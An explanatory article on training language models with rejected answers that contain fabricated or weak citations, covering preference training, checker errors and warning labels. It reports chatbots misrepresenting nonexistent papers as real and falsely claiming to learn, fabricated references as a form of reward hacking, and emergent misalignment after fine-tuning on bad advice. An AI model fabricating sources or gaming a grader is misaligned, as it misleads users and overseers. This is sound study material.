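# Training language models on rejected answers: fabricated and weak citations as negative examples

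## How a model learns from answers, and what can be done with a rejected one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes cite published works that do not exist. When a person or an automatic checker rejects an answer for bad sourcing, a developer can use that answer in training as an example of what not to write. This is part of post-training, the stage in which a developer adjusts a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents.

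In November 2023 Hayley Born, an ear, nose and throat specialist at Columbia University, was using Google's chatbot Bard to prepare a talk on airway care and asked it for citations. *A Case of Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Hallucination* (Colasacco and Born, 2024) reports that the first was "Telemedicine for the management of airway stenosis", with a journal, year, volume, issue and page numbers. Born searched Google Scholar, PubMed and the journal's website and found no such article, and its digital identifier returned an error. Bard still produced a summary when she asked for one, and repeated the citation when she asked for a link. It apologized only when she asked outright whether the paper existed, and added that it was "always learning". She then tried a Microsoft chatbot, which replied that it had found the article and supplied an abstract, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots 'hallucinate'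 a research paper that doesn't exist*.

The assurance was unfounded, at least for that conversation, because a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. Born's rejection could change later answers only if Google kept the exchange and trained a model on it.

The problem has continued since Bard. Librarians report getting more requests for works that chatbots have made up, according to WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026). Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a fabricated reference looks as well supported as a real one to any grader who does not check.

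A rejected answer is a model output that a person or a checker has judged unacceptable, here because of its sources. The reply Born got from Bard was rejected because it contained a fabricated citation. Other answers are rejected because they cite a real work that does not support the claim or is too unreliable to support it. A rejected answer becomes a negative example once someone uses it in training as an example of what the model should not produce.

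### Probabilities over answers

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, the program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

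p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If a reference runs to 40 tokens and the model gives each of them probability 0.95, the whole string comes out at about 0.13. No factor in that product involves looking anything up. A plausible surname follows a plausible title, a volume number follows the name of a journal, and every token can be a good continuation of the ones before it while the string as a whole refers to nothing. (Some chatbots do search first. That puts retrieved text into the prompt, and the model still generates the reference token by token.)

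A model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. None gave the right title or year, and the three false titles had little in common.

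The output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to all the answers it could give to a prompt. A real one spreads over an astronomical number of strings. For following what training does, four answers are enough. Suppose that a user asks for a source for some claim, and that the model's distribution looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Probability before training |
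|---|---|
| Fabricated reference A | 0.50 |
| Fabricated reference B | 0.20 |
| A real reference | 0.20 |
| Abstention: the model states that it has no source to give | 0.10 |

On average, seven of every ten draws would be fabrications. A program that always took the most probable answer would give only A, even though a good reference has a one-in-five probability.

### What a training step changes

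In a training step, software calculates how some measure of success depends on each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve that measure. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must still sum to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers that of others. The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so a training step on one question also shifts the probabilities of answers to other questions.

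*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives the standard approximation for this spillover. When a developer trains on prompt x with answer y, the log-probabilities at another prompt x′ change by roughly

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

η is the step size, and G is the gradient of the training loss at x, which determines how the step pushes the scores there. K measures how strongly the shared weights couple the two prompts. A converts the change in scores at x′ into a change in probabilities, given what the model currently predicts. The formula holds directly only for the first token of an answer, since each later token also depends on the text already written. If Google had trained Bard to avoid the nonexistent telemedicine paper it cited, K would have governed how that training affected its answer to a question about, say,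 heart valves. K may be large because two prompts share a topic or a format, and it does not measure whether a paper exists.

Training methods differ in the signal they give the model. Imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of the text shown, token by token. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts this per-token update with methods that act on whole responses and can also give negative feedback. Plain imitation can't give negative feedback because it makes any text used for training more likely.

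Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. *DiARC* (2026), which builds such pairs for visual puzzles, writes them as (x, y⁺, y⁻). In the older method, the developer first fits a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score, to many human comparisons, and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the model. Both methods learn from a relative signal, so an answer counts as accepted even if it was only the less bad of the two.

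Reward-based training can also score single answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which a program checks each answer and returns +1 or −1, and every token in the answer receives that reward. This is blunt for sourced writing, because one fabricated reference would give every token on a page of otherwise sound prose a reward of −1.

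The rejected answers can come from the model being trained or from another model. Zhu and colleagues train on-policy, meaning that the current model produces the answers that the program grades. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, contrasts GRPO, a reward-based method that generates new answers at every iteration, with imitation training and DPO, which usually use a fixed collection. With the four answers above, about five in seven of the on-policy rejections would be A, and as A became rarer, the model would produce B more often. A collection of rejected answers from another model might contain a thousand fabricated references but neither A nor B.

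### Five uses for a rejected answer

The simplest thing a developer can do with a rejected answer is discard it. Lambert describes the usual procedure, rejection sampling, in which the developer generates several answers to each prompt, scores them, and runs imitation training on the best. In the four-answer example, the real reference and perhaps the abstention would survive, and the model would be trained to write more answers like them. A and B would become less likely only because other answers became more likely, and it is unclear by how much. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned a model on the correct answers to 6,615 school science questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice test questions rose from 60% to 66%, and the correct answers became more likely, but the likelihood of the plausible wrong answers hardly fell. Those were near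 misses, wrong answers that closely resemble right ones. A well-formed phantom paper is also a near miss, because it has the form of a real reference.

A developer can also repair the answer and run imitation training on the repaired version. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), in its review of earlier work on reasoning, describes this as a common strategy, often with a stronger model doing the rewriting. For a citation, the repair is either a real supporting reference or a plain statement that the model has none. This trains the model to give the right answer to that prompt, but it gives the model no information about what was wrong unless the training text includes the original mistake. Training on real references that the model rarely saw in earlier training may also teach it to write references it has no basis for, because to the model they are arbitrary strings. Kalai and colleagues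 cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate of false statements and later raised it.

The developer can also keep the bad answer unchanged and attach a warning label, which is text or a tag saying that the answer is bad. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* lists variants that put a prefix on the faulty text or present it explicitly as a mistake. This is still imitation training, so the model has to learn that this kind of text goes with this label. The developer hopes that the bad text will become less likely when the label is absent. This is risky because the training step raises the probability of the words the label warns about. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found that models trained on insecure code wrapped in warnings learned to produce the code.

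Penalty training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, either alone or relative to an accepted one. A pure penalty, which uses only the rejected answer, doesn't specify what should replace it. Zhu and colleagues tried this on a small model with 7,500 mathematics problems, training it only on its own wrong solutions. The share of test problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% from a standard method that also rewarded right answers. According to their analysis, the lost probability goes to other candidates in proportion to what the model already gave them. This helps when the right answer is already the leading alternative, as it often seems to have been in those problems. In the example above, however, fabricated reference B has the same probability as the real reference, so both would gain equally.

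The last use leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate judge to tell rejected answers from accepted ones. Hamdan and Yuret built a judge from two copies of their model, one trained on right answers and the other trained to imitate only wrong ones. They scored each candidate answer by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus its log-likelihood under the second. Accuracy reached 81%, and going from 64 wrong answers to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points. Training on wrong answers in this way would spoil a model meant for answering questions, but it made a good judge. The combined system cannot easily write its own answers, so they tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

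A judge can filter answers before a user sees them, or it can supply the scores for penalty training, which is roughly what a reward model does. Citation checkers don't have to learn from rejected answers, and some just query databases. Checkers also make mistakes. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, the machine-learning conference ICLR reported a significant rate of false alarms when it screened its 2026 submissions for fabricated references.

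### What a fall in bad citations can mean

Suppose a developer penalises rejected answers for a while and the share of fabricated references falls from 70% to 10%. The output distribution has improved, but this doesn't show that the model has learned recognition, the ability to tell bad sourcing from good in cases not seen in training. Recognition would explain the fall, but so would other changes. The model may have become less likely to cite A and B in particular, and still be as likely to invent a paper on the next topic. It may have become less likely to write anything shaped like a journal reference. Or it may have fallen back on a few famous papers whose details it reproduces reliably, whether or not they bear on the question. The question about training on negative examples is therefore whether recognition caused any of the improvement.

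Kalai and colleagues prove a result that makes the distinction precise. They divide plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and turn a language model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They test that classifier on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of errors among the statements the model generates and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of the test mixture that it misclassifies. The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as there are with references. The remaining term, δ, measures miscalibration: take all the statements that the model rates above the threshold, and compare the total probability it gives them with their total probability in the training data.

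After its first stage of training, a model has a small δ, so it can avoid errors only if its probabilities also separate valid statements from invalid ones. After post-training, δ may no longer be small. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* observes that post-training tends to reduce false statements but worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that outputs "I don't know" to everything. It makes no errors, but as a classifier it gets about half the test mixture wrong, because nearly every valid statement falls below the threshold along with the invalid ones. A δ near 1 accounts for the gap between the two error rates.

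Errors can therefore fall because err_iiv has fallen or because δ has risen, and a count of bad citations does not distinguish between the two. err_iiv itself measures only how well the model's probabilities for its answers separate valid answers from invalid ones. A network might contain usable information about whether a paper exists that doesn't affect what it writes, and finding that information would take a different kind of test.

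## What makes a citation bad, and how far the label can be trusted

Training on rejected answers works well only if the checker rejects the right ones. If it labels a real paper as fake, the model learns to avoid a good reference. If it tests only whether papers exist, the labels don't indicate whether those papers support the claims.

### Four faults

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for such references in papers from three computational-linguistics conferences. One of their examples is "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", attributed to Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black and placed in volume 10 of a real journal. No such paper exists, and the title links to a paper on another subject.

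A reference can also point to a real work but get its details wrong. Sakai and colleagues found one that cuts off the title after "large language models for natural", though readers can still find the paper. The same error appears in the academic search engine Semantic Scholar.

Auditors differ on which errors make a reference fabricated. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or venue as a slip, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. Sakai and colleagues count a reference as fabricated if two key details, such as the venue and the page numbers, match no reliable source. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gives each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and accepts it as real if it scores at least 80. A reference with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors therefore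 just passes, although Naboulsi would call it fabricated. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) instead proposes a severity scale that separates references to nonexistent works from references that mix valid and invented details.

An unsupportive citation names a real work that does not support the claim. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a since-retracted study of China's space industry whose references included a Chinese government policy document on eye health. According to *MuninAI* (2026), a checking framework called CiteTracer treats existence and support as separate questions. A program can test for existence from the reference alone, but testing for support takes more work because a person or program has to read both the source and the sentence that cites it.

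A weak source is real and relevant but too unreliable for the claim. Suppose an answer gives the safe daily dose of a drug and cites a Reddit thread in which users recommend that dose. The thread is real and supports the answer, but it is too unreliable to base a dose on. It would be a reasonable source, though, for the claim that users discuss the drug online. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports on three models with web search that answered expert-written questions from 32 fields. Reddit accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links and under 1% of the links from each of the other two models. The study tested only whether the links worked, so it doesn't show how many of the Reddit links were weak sources for the claims they accompanied.

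The standard also varies by field. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found preprints (versions posted without peer review) for 112 of 250 sampled papers in quantum computing, but for only one in 250 in medicine. Citing a preprint is ordinary practice in physics, but a doctor who bases a treatment decision on one probably needs to explain why.

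Whether a paper exists doesn't depend on the question or the field. A reference to a nonexistent paper is bad in any answer, so training can make it less likely everywhere without harming good answers. A weak source, however, can appear in both a correctly rejected answer about dosage and a correctly accepted answer about online discussion. To learn from that pair, a model has to relate the source to the claim it supports. If training just makes the source less likely, the model will also cite it less in answers where it is appropriate.

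### How common fabrication is now

In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Later papers often quote these figures, but both models are long out of date.

Naser's audit covers ten commercial models and 69,557 references in four fields. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, up from 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. Every model fabricated more when the prompt asked for "recent" work than when it asked for "seminal" work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Most of the ten are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, so the range is weak evidence about the strongest models.

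The lowest rates in that audit may come partly from citing fewer and better-known papers. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave about half as many references as most of the other models, and the ones Naser could verify had median citation counts above 1,000, compared with 359 to 743 for the other eight models.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to supply references for passages of biomedical text. The models fabricated 55% of the references, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), which notes that the work has not yet been peer reviewed. The GPT-3.5 figure is also 55%, but this is a coincidence, since the tasks differ.

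Web search lowers the rate of fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. Rao and colleagues checked the links in answers from eight models with search and two research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They counted a link as hallucinated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never stored a copy. The rates ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. The two agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with search, but Google's agent accounts for the gap. Its rate was 13.3% over 11,309 links, while OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5% over 4,121, below the average for the eight models. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, although their test also counts a real page as hallucinated if it has gone offline and the archive never copied it. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

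Models can also get citation details wrong when they search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for each one's entry in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographies. The models could search the web and nearly always did. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details and invented 1.8%. They got 92.7% of the details right for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for very recent ones.

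A small share of fabricated references gets past authors and reviewers into print. Sakai and colleagues checked 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences and found at least one fabricated reference in 295. Of these papers, 20 were from 2024 and 275 were from 2025, or 2.6% of the 2025 total. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026) confirmed 3 fabricated references at a computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the conference's papers contained at least one.

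Estimates of fabricated references across the whole literature depend heavily on the method. A research letter in *The Lancet* found 4,046 in 2.5 million biomedical papers published since 2023. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which also covers about 2.5 million papers, estimates 146,932 for 2025 alone. The comparison in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) suggests one reason for the gap. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, identifiers that publishers and libraries assign to papers and that made-up references often lack. The larger estimate is based on how much the share of titles missing from scholarly databases rose above its level before language models.

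### How the labels are made

The easiest way to label a reference is to have software search an index of publications for its title and flag the reference if nothing matches closely enough. Sakai and colleagues began this way, and their software flagged references in 2,950 papers. When they checked by hand, they found fabricated references in only 295 of those papers, or one in ten. Many of the false alarms came from errors in reading the PDF files. Only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference had a real problem, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

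Naboulsi tested lookup against human judgement on 50 references. Lookup in five databases supplied one set of labels, and Naboulsi supplied the other by hand without seeing the lookup results. The two sets agreed on 46% of the references. Since 44 of the references were real, a program that labelled every reference "real" would have scored 88%. The labels also included "fabricated" and "unverifiable", so some of the disagreements may be references that lookup could not settle, rather than real works that it labelled fake. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for agreement runs from 33% to 60%. Naboulsi was also the only human annotator, so we can't tell how often another careful reader would have disagreed with the hand labels.

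Court cases show why lookup does so badly. Academic indexes do not cover American case law, so a real opinion can be missing from all of them. Naboulsi therefore checked legal references against CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and recorded unmatched ones as unverifiable. Without that rule, the software would have labelled real but little-known opinions as fabricated.

Lookup also passes some fabricated references. In a later hand check, 8 of 20 references that the databases had confirmed as real were fabricated. An index can even list a paper that doesn't exist. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", a paper supposedly from a 2024 conference but missing from its proceedings. Other papers had already cited it.

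Many websites refuse requests from software, and a crude link checker would count those links as dead. In the expert-question test by Rao and colleagues, refusals made up 6.6% to 17.0% of all links, depending on the model, and most came from academic publishers. When they opened a sample of the refused links in a real browser, 99.7% worked. A developer who used a crude checker to label training data would penalise the model for linking to journals.

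A second method gives the reference to a judge, here a language model that can search the web. Naboulsi used one to review every reference that lookup had not confirmed. On the 50 hand-labelled references, the combined system agreed with the human labels 96% of the time. Calling every reference real would have matched only four fewer labels, so Naboulsi drew a harder sample of 150 with more fabrications. In that sample, the judge was right about 43 of the 45 references it called real after the databases had failed to confirm them, but only 48 of the 60 it called fabricated, so most of its errors were real works labelled as fabricated.

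With court cases, the judge probably erred the other way, accepting some fabricated citations as real. It labeled 57% of legal references real, compared with 34% of academic ones and 27% of medical ones. It could search the web but not CourtListener. An American case citation gives the parties' names, then the volume and page of the opinion, and a quick search may confirm only the names. Naboulsi concedes that the study may undercount fabricated cases for this reason and leaves the problem unresolved.

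The judge's standard also shifted during the work. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 references fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of material had hardly changed. It searched less for part of that time, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed near 50% even after its searching recovered, and Naboulsi could not establish why. If such a judge labelled a training set, it could mark the same reference acceptable in one batch and fabricated in the next.

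All of this work relies on human checking as its standard, but human checking is slow and requires expertise. Business News This Week reports that two experts reviewed 400 references that an automated tool had flagged in science and engineering papers and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated. Naboulsi warns that a second annotator would have to know how to trace a court citation, because otherwise any disagreement would only reflect unfamiliarity with the law. Some studies use less human checking. Naser had another language model with web search check 75 references that the software had labelled fabricated, and it found 8 of them to be real, though that result depends on how reliable the second model is.

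None of these methods, as used here, measures whether a cited work supports the claim it is cited for. Naboulsi planned to count real works that do not support the claims made for them, but the count was zero because the judge never used that label. Training on these labels would give a model information about whether cited works exist, but not about whether they support the claims or are weak sources.

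### What a wrong label teaches

Suppose a model writes 100 references and 30 are fabricated. A checker flags 90% of the fabricated ones and mistakenly flags 20% of the real ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Real | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

Of the 41 flagged references, 14 are real, so about a third of the negative examples are mislabeled. Three fabricated references are also not flagged and are used in training as good references.

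The proportion depends on how much the model fabricates. If b is the share of fabricated references, d the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of real ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged references that are real = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d·b)

If a checker flags 90% of bad citations and 20% of good ones, and 30% of the model's citations are bad, then 34% of the flagged citations are actually good. If training cuts the share of bad citations to 10%, that figure rises to 67%. With on-policy training, the labels therefore get worse as the model gets better unless the developer also improves the checker. The low rate of fabrication in published papers likewise helps explain why nine in ten of the papers that Sakai and colleagues' software flagged were clean.

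A developer usually accepts or rejects a whole answer, so the checker's mistakes alone favour answers with fewer references. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 20% of real references, its errors are independent, and one flag is enough to reject an answer. An answer with five real references then passes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while an equally sound answer with one reference passes 80% of the time.

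The example so far assumes that the false alarms are spread evenly over the real references. Suppose instead that 50 of the 70 real works are well known and 20 are obscure, and that 12 of the 14 false alarms fall on the obscure ones. The checker then labels as bad 4% of the well-known real works and 60% of the obscure real ones. Because training can use only these labels, the model can reduce its penalties by no longer citing obscure works, without learning to tell whether a work exists.

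There are two reasons to expect this kind of skew. First, indexes are incomplete and miss some little-known court opinions. Second, Rao and Callison-Burch found that models get more details wrong for rarely cited papers, and a garbled title or author list makes a real paper harder to match.

Even accurate labels would leave some room for shortcuts. Naser trained a small classifier on only the text of references. Given one fabricated and one real reference, it ranked the fabricated one as more suspect about 88% of the time, and 83% of the time when the references came from a language model whose output was not in its training data. This suggests that fabricated references tend to differ from real ones in form, so a model trained on perfect labels could learn to avoid that form.

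A developer can leave out references that the checker cannot settle, which avoids penalising a real work just because an index lacks it. In Naboulsi's study, lookup alone left 35% of 40,840 references unsettled. If most of the real works among them are obscure, leaving them out makes obscure works rare in the accepted answers used for training.

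## Training on bad answers with a warning label attached

Adding a warning label to a rejected answer takes little work, because nobody has to write a corrected answer or change the training method. But the label has to counteract what the model would otherwise learn from the answer.

### Wrong answers without a label

Wrong answers sometimes make good training material. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 long solutions to mathematics problems, each ending in a wrong answer. The trained model scored 41.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, while the standard chat version of the same model scored 10.0%. Training on 19,000 solutions that reached the right answers to the same problems gave 52.8%.

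Yang and colleagues found self-checking and changes of approach in the failed solutions. A solution could contain pages of useful technique and still end in the wrong number, and the model learned the technique along with the mistakes. A rejected answer about heart valves might likewise contain a sound explanation and one invented reference. But nothing in the invented reference is worth imitating. Training on it makes the model more likely to repeat that reference, and probably to invent references for other questions too.

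Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked it 44 questions that might draw out malicious, illegal or unethical replies, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers caused significant misalignment, while the matching sets of right answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

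Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and fabricated references are usually wrong in a subtle way. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it took 75%. The effect also appears in models not made by OpenAI. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards.

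Wang and colleagues explain the spread in terms of characters. Pretraining text includes many kinds of speaker, and some who give bad advice also behave badly in other ways. Training can make bad advice more probable by strengthening the model's internal patterns for such a speaker, which also makes the speaker's other habits more probable.

These experiments show that imitating bad answers can affect much more of a model's behavior than the answers it was trained on, but they are weak evidence that training on fabricated references would make a model malicious. The wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, and none of the eight fields was about sourcing. The effect was also easy to reverse. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

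### Before the answer or after it

Let x be the prompt, y the rejected answer and b the label "bad". If the label comes after the answer, imitation training on the whole text raises

log p(y | x) + log p(b | x, y)

Unlabelled imitation training raises the same term, log p(y | x). The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a label at the end can't change the loss on any token of the answer. Training therefore teaches the model to write the bad answer just as much as it would without the label, and also teaches it to write "bad" afterward.

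If the label comes before the answer, training raises

log p(b | x) + log p(y | x, b)

Training now makes the answer more probable in a context that contains the warning label. The formula doesn't include p(y | x, g), the probability of the same answer after the label "good", so training doesn't directly change it. It will probably still rise at first, because both probabilities depend on the same weights and the two contexts differ by only a word. To teach the model to distinguish the labels, the developer also needs acceptable answers preceded by the label "good".

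The developer can also calculate the loss on the label alone, which leaves only log p(b | x, y). This trains the model to judge the bad answer without directly raising the probability that it will produce that answer. Training may still change how the model writes, because judging and writing use the same weights.

If the loss covers both label and answer, the total is log p(y, b | x) whether the label comes first or last. A model that fitted the training data perfectly would therefore produce bad answers equally often with either order when no label is supplied. Putting the label first lets the developer later supply "good" and sample only from the answers that go with it. If the label comes last, the developer learns it only after the model has written the whole answer.

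A model trained with both labels in front also contains a judge. By Bayes' rule,

log [p(g | x, y) / p(b | x, y)] = log p(y | x, g) − log p(y | x, b) + log [p(g | x) / p(b | x)]

The difference between the two answer terms is the score that Hamdan and Yuret calculated from two separately trained copies of their model. Computing it for real and invented references that the model had not seen in training would give a developer some evidence of whether the model can tell them apart.

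Developers differ on where to put the description of a document and whether to train the model to predict it. For an open model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) put a description before each pretraining document, including its source and whether it was a book, a paper or a web page. It initially trained the model to predict both the description and the document, but later dropped the loss on the description. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tested descriptions placed after the document, which the model had to predict. Some of these let the model reach the same performance with 20% less text, but descriptions at the front saved more text on average. A quality score at the end helped when it had one digit but not when it had two.

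Developers can't always choose the loss. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), OpenAI's fine-tuning service calculates the loss only on the assistant's words. On such a service, a model would be trained to write a warning placed inside the answer but not one placed in the prompt.

### When nobody supplies the label

An ordinary user asks a question without adding a label. The model may then write one itself, or it may answer with a blend of what it learned under each label. In the simplest case,

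p(fabricated | x) = p(b | x) · p(fabricated | x, b) + p(g | x) · p(fabricated | x, g)

As an invented example, suppose the bad label has probability 0.3, and the model fabricates a reference in 90% of answers under that label and 5% under the good one.

| Label | Probability of the label | Fabrication under it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Good | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
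| Total | 1.00 | | 0.305 |

Without a label, 30.5% of answers contain a fabrication, compared with 5% when the developer inserts the good label before every answer. Nearly nine-tenths of the fabrications in unlabelled use come from answers the model writes as if they had the bad label. If training had separated the labels less well, with fabrication rates of 60% under the bad label and 20% under the good one, the unlabelled rate would be 32%, almost the same as before. A developer who tested only unlabelled prompts could therefore miss most of what the model had learned from the labels.

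The imperfect checker in the earlier example, which flagged 41 of 100 references, gives a similar result. A model that exactly reproduced the mix of real and fabricated references in each group would fabricate 66% of its references under the bad label and 5% under the good one. Without a label, it would fabricate 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05, or 30%, the rate it started with.

Under the good label, the model would also learn the checker's mistakes, including any bias against obscure works. The 5% figure wouldn't hold for every new question either. If the model knows no real reference on a subject, adding the label won't give it one.

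### Warnings with nothing to contrast them

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar tested warnings on code. He fine-tuned versions of the small model Llama-3.2-3B on clean code mixed with different kinds of material about security flaws, then gave them new programming tasks in which such flaws were plausible.

| Material mixed with clean code | Outputs containing flawed code |
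|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references to flaws in other contexts | 23.3% |
| Only clean code, with extra secure examples | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that models learn flagged content at the same rate whether or not the training examples carry warnings. The study shows that a model can learn to write flawed code from examples with warnings, since 76.7% is far above the baseline. Its evidence that the warnings made no difference is weaker.

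Enkhbayar does not say how many outputs he scored. All six percentages in the table fit 30 outputs per condition, which would mean 25 flawed outputs after direct training and 23 after training with warnings. (Another figure in the paper, 12% of outputs repeating warnings after the prose training, doesn't fit 30, so 30 is a guess.) With 30 outputs per condition, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which Enkhbayar used, gives a p-value of about 0.75, and a rough 95% interval for the benefit of the warnings runs from −14 to +27 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with warnings that do nothing, remove almost a third of the flawed outputs, or make things somewhat worse.

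A non-significant result means only that the experiment did not detect a difference between the two conditions. Showing that they are nearly equal would require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within a margin too small to matter. At rates like these, narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take nearly 500 outputs per condition. Enkhbayar would also need several training runs per condition, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

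Every output from the warning-trained model repeated the warning, but the evaluation found flawed code in only 76.7% of them. The model had learned to include the warning in a standard opening, whether or not it was true of the code that followed. In the leak calculation, this means the bad label had a probability close to 1. Enkhbayar mentions no matching label on the clean code and did not supply one when he tested the model, so the experiment doesn't show how a pair of labels would have performed.

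He also looked inside a different small model, Gemma-2-2B, and found a feature linked to code execution that was strongly active whether or not the flawed code came with a warning, and much weaker in outputs with secure code. Enkhbayar takes this as evidence that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing one. But the model was writing flawed code in both cases, so a feature for that kind of code should be active in both. Other parts of the network could still represent the warning.

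Other results also cast doubt on warnings that reproduce the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models by showing them a record of their own failed call to a software tool. Over a fixed set of candidate calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of this effect. Gumaan changed only the models' input, not their training, but the result suggests that quoting a bad string can make it more likely even when the surrounding text reports that it failed. For citations, a developer could describe the fault ("the answer cited a paper that no index lists") and leave out the invented title. Enkhbayar's prose condition is consistent with this. It had flaws in 33.3% of outputs, which isn't clearly different from the baseline, assuming 30 outputs.

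Larger models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and asked them again with a "not" inserted. Each model repeated its original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna did this about half the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident of the original answer. According to Yoon and colleagues, "not" causes models to suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative, and models repeat the original answer when the suppression is too weak.

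A model can also understand a warning and still learn what it warns against. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents asserting false facts, some of which opened with a disclaimer that the content was false. The models easily spotted the disclaimer when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. But the disclaimers reduced belief only in egregious falsehoods, with little or no effect on more plausible ones. If the same holds for references, a warning would help least with the fabrications that are hardest to spot.

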